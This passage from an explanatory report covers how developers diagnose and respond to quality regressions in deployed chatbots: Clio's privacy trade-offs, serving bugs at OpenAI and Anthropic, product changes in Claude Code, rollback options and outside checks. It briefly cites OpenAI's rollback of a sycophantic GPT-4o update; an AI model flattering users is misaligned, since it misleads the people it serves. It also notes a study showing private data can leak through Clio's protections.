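The team compared its summaries with those from a simplified copy of Clio. The team's summaries covered 72% of the copy's topics at the weakest privacy setting and only 8% at the strongest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step towards more privacy cut the number of clusters by 11% but the topics covered by 36%, so the method may systematically drop certain kinds of conversation. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds. An LLM judge still preferred the private summaries in 64% of comparisons at the strongest setting, so its preferences didn't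 reveal the lost topics. The privacy guarantee also applies to single conversations, so a user with many of them gets weaker protection.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and found that private information can leak even through several layers of informal protections. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring further safeguards.

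### When the model hasn't changed

A fault in serving, the work of running a finished model on servers, can make replies worse even though the trained model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) describes an obvious case. On 20 February 2024, an optimisation introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for words. On some configurations of graphics chips, the model chose slightly wrong numbers, so ChatGPT wrote nonsense. OpenAI had identified the issue seven minutes after posting its first notice, and reported normal operation about seven and a half hours after posting it.

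Subtler faults take much longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped:

| Fault | Effect on replies | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Lower quality | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | Three models, between 25 August and 2 September |
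| Compiler bug | The likeliest next word was sometimes missing from the options | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for two other models |

The stray characters look just like a language fault caused by training, so an auditor with results broken down only by language might suspect votes from Thai or Chinese users. A breakdown by server type would have pointed to the real cause. Customers who used the same models through other companies' platforms never got the stray characters. Developers should therefore treat hardware, server group and platform as slices too.

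The routing fault also affected some people far more than others. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people could have received bad replies throughout a conversation even though the fault affected only 0.8% of requests.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to link them to particular changes. Withholding each change from a separate small, random group of users could have provided that link, at least for changes that can be limited to some users.

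The developer can check the servers by sending the same prompts to the same model on different ones. If the replies differ between servers by more than they normally do between repeated runs, the servers are at fault. The developer has to repeat each prompt many times, because with the compiler bug the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Product changes can also make a model seem worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three from March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a new instruction made replies shorter. Each affected a different slice of traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a general decline.

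### Choosing a response

After finding a fault, a developer has four main options:

| Response | Typical time once decided | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | May damage other behaviour, and leaves the model's tendency in place |
| Restore the old version for everyone | About a day | Removes the update's improvements |
| Switch one slice to another version | Hours, if the switch already exists | Depends on identifying the slice correctly |
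| Retrain the model | Weeks | May cause new regressions, so the audit starts again |

The times are rough. For the first two, they match OpenAI's response to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Testing can miss a regression caused by a prompt change. Anthropic tested the instruction for shorter replies for weeks without seeing a regression, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. Restoring the higher reasoning setting took 34 days, and fixing the bug that deleted earlier reasoning took 15. Anthropic spent much of that time recognising or locating the problem, so faster detection may matter more than a faster rollback.

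Full rollback is the best default when a fault is severe and widespread, provided the developer has checked that the old version doesn't share it. Even then, withdrawing a model may distress some users. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the Australian technology publication Information Age reported that people who considered the older model a companion said they were distressed at losing it. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for all paying users, according to VentureBeat, but not for people on free accounts, who may have been just as attached.

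Switching a single slice is attractive when the shift is narrow. By October 2025, ChatGPT was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. OpenAI then updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, and began sending some of those messages to it for quicker replies. With this approach, classifier errors put some people on the wrong version. At the accuracy assumed above, a tenth of the people in distress would stay on the faulty version, and in a product with 10 million users, about 100,000 people would be switched unnecessarily.

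OpenAI has limited a feature called safety summaries to conversations about self-harm and harm to others. It checked for side effects in everyday chats and found no meaningful difference in user preference. This suggests that the feature doesn't annoy users in those chats, but an independent measure of usefulness would be stronger evidence that it has no side effects.

Retraining is the only option that changes the model's tendency itself. OpenAI began releasing its updated GPT-5 on 3 October, seven weeks after the August version it used for comparison. A developer will often need a temporary fix while retraining is under way.

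### What outsiders can check

Release notes list the dates of changes and the users who receive them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, for example, GPT-6 reached paying users from 7 October 2026 and free users from the next day, with different models for the two groups. An outsider can check whether complaints follow the same order. The notes describe features and intended improvements, but they seldom include measured changes in behaviour and never break these down by language or type of user.

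Release notes can help rule out explanations for a change in a model's answers. In a note dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI said it had lowered the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times of GPT-5.2 on 10 January and had accidentally lowered "Extended" as well. Someone who had noticed worse answers in January could learn from the note that the thinking time had changed, which could explain the decline without any retraining.

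Developers who pay for direct access can often use a pinned version, whose name always refers to the same model. Other names refer to whichever version is current. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a February update under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". An outsider can run the same prompts on a pinned and a current version every day. If only the current version's answers change, an update is the likely cause. If both versions' answers change on the same day, the servers are a more likely cause. This test doesn't reproduce ChatGPT itself, which has its own system prompt, memory and routing.

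Public complaints have been right more than once. Willison (2026) noted that two months of complaints about Claude Code stemmed from real problems, though not in the models themselves. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. But complaints can't show how common a problem is, and people who write in less common languages may have more trouble getting noticed. Company status pages help establish when events happened. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company had found the causes of that summer's faults by 12 September 2025, five days before it published the full explanation.

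Only the developer can see how often a behaviour occurs in real traffic, which users got which version, and whether their votes helped train it. Outsiders are beginning to get access to some of this information. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries of the resulting clusters. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the company reported that hired testers couldn't identify any users, but they believe that those tests didn't rule out their attack and that wider access gives outsiders more reason to try it.
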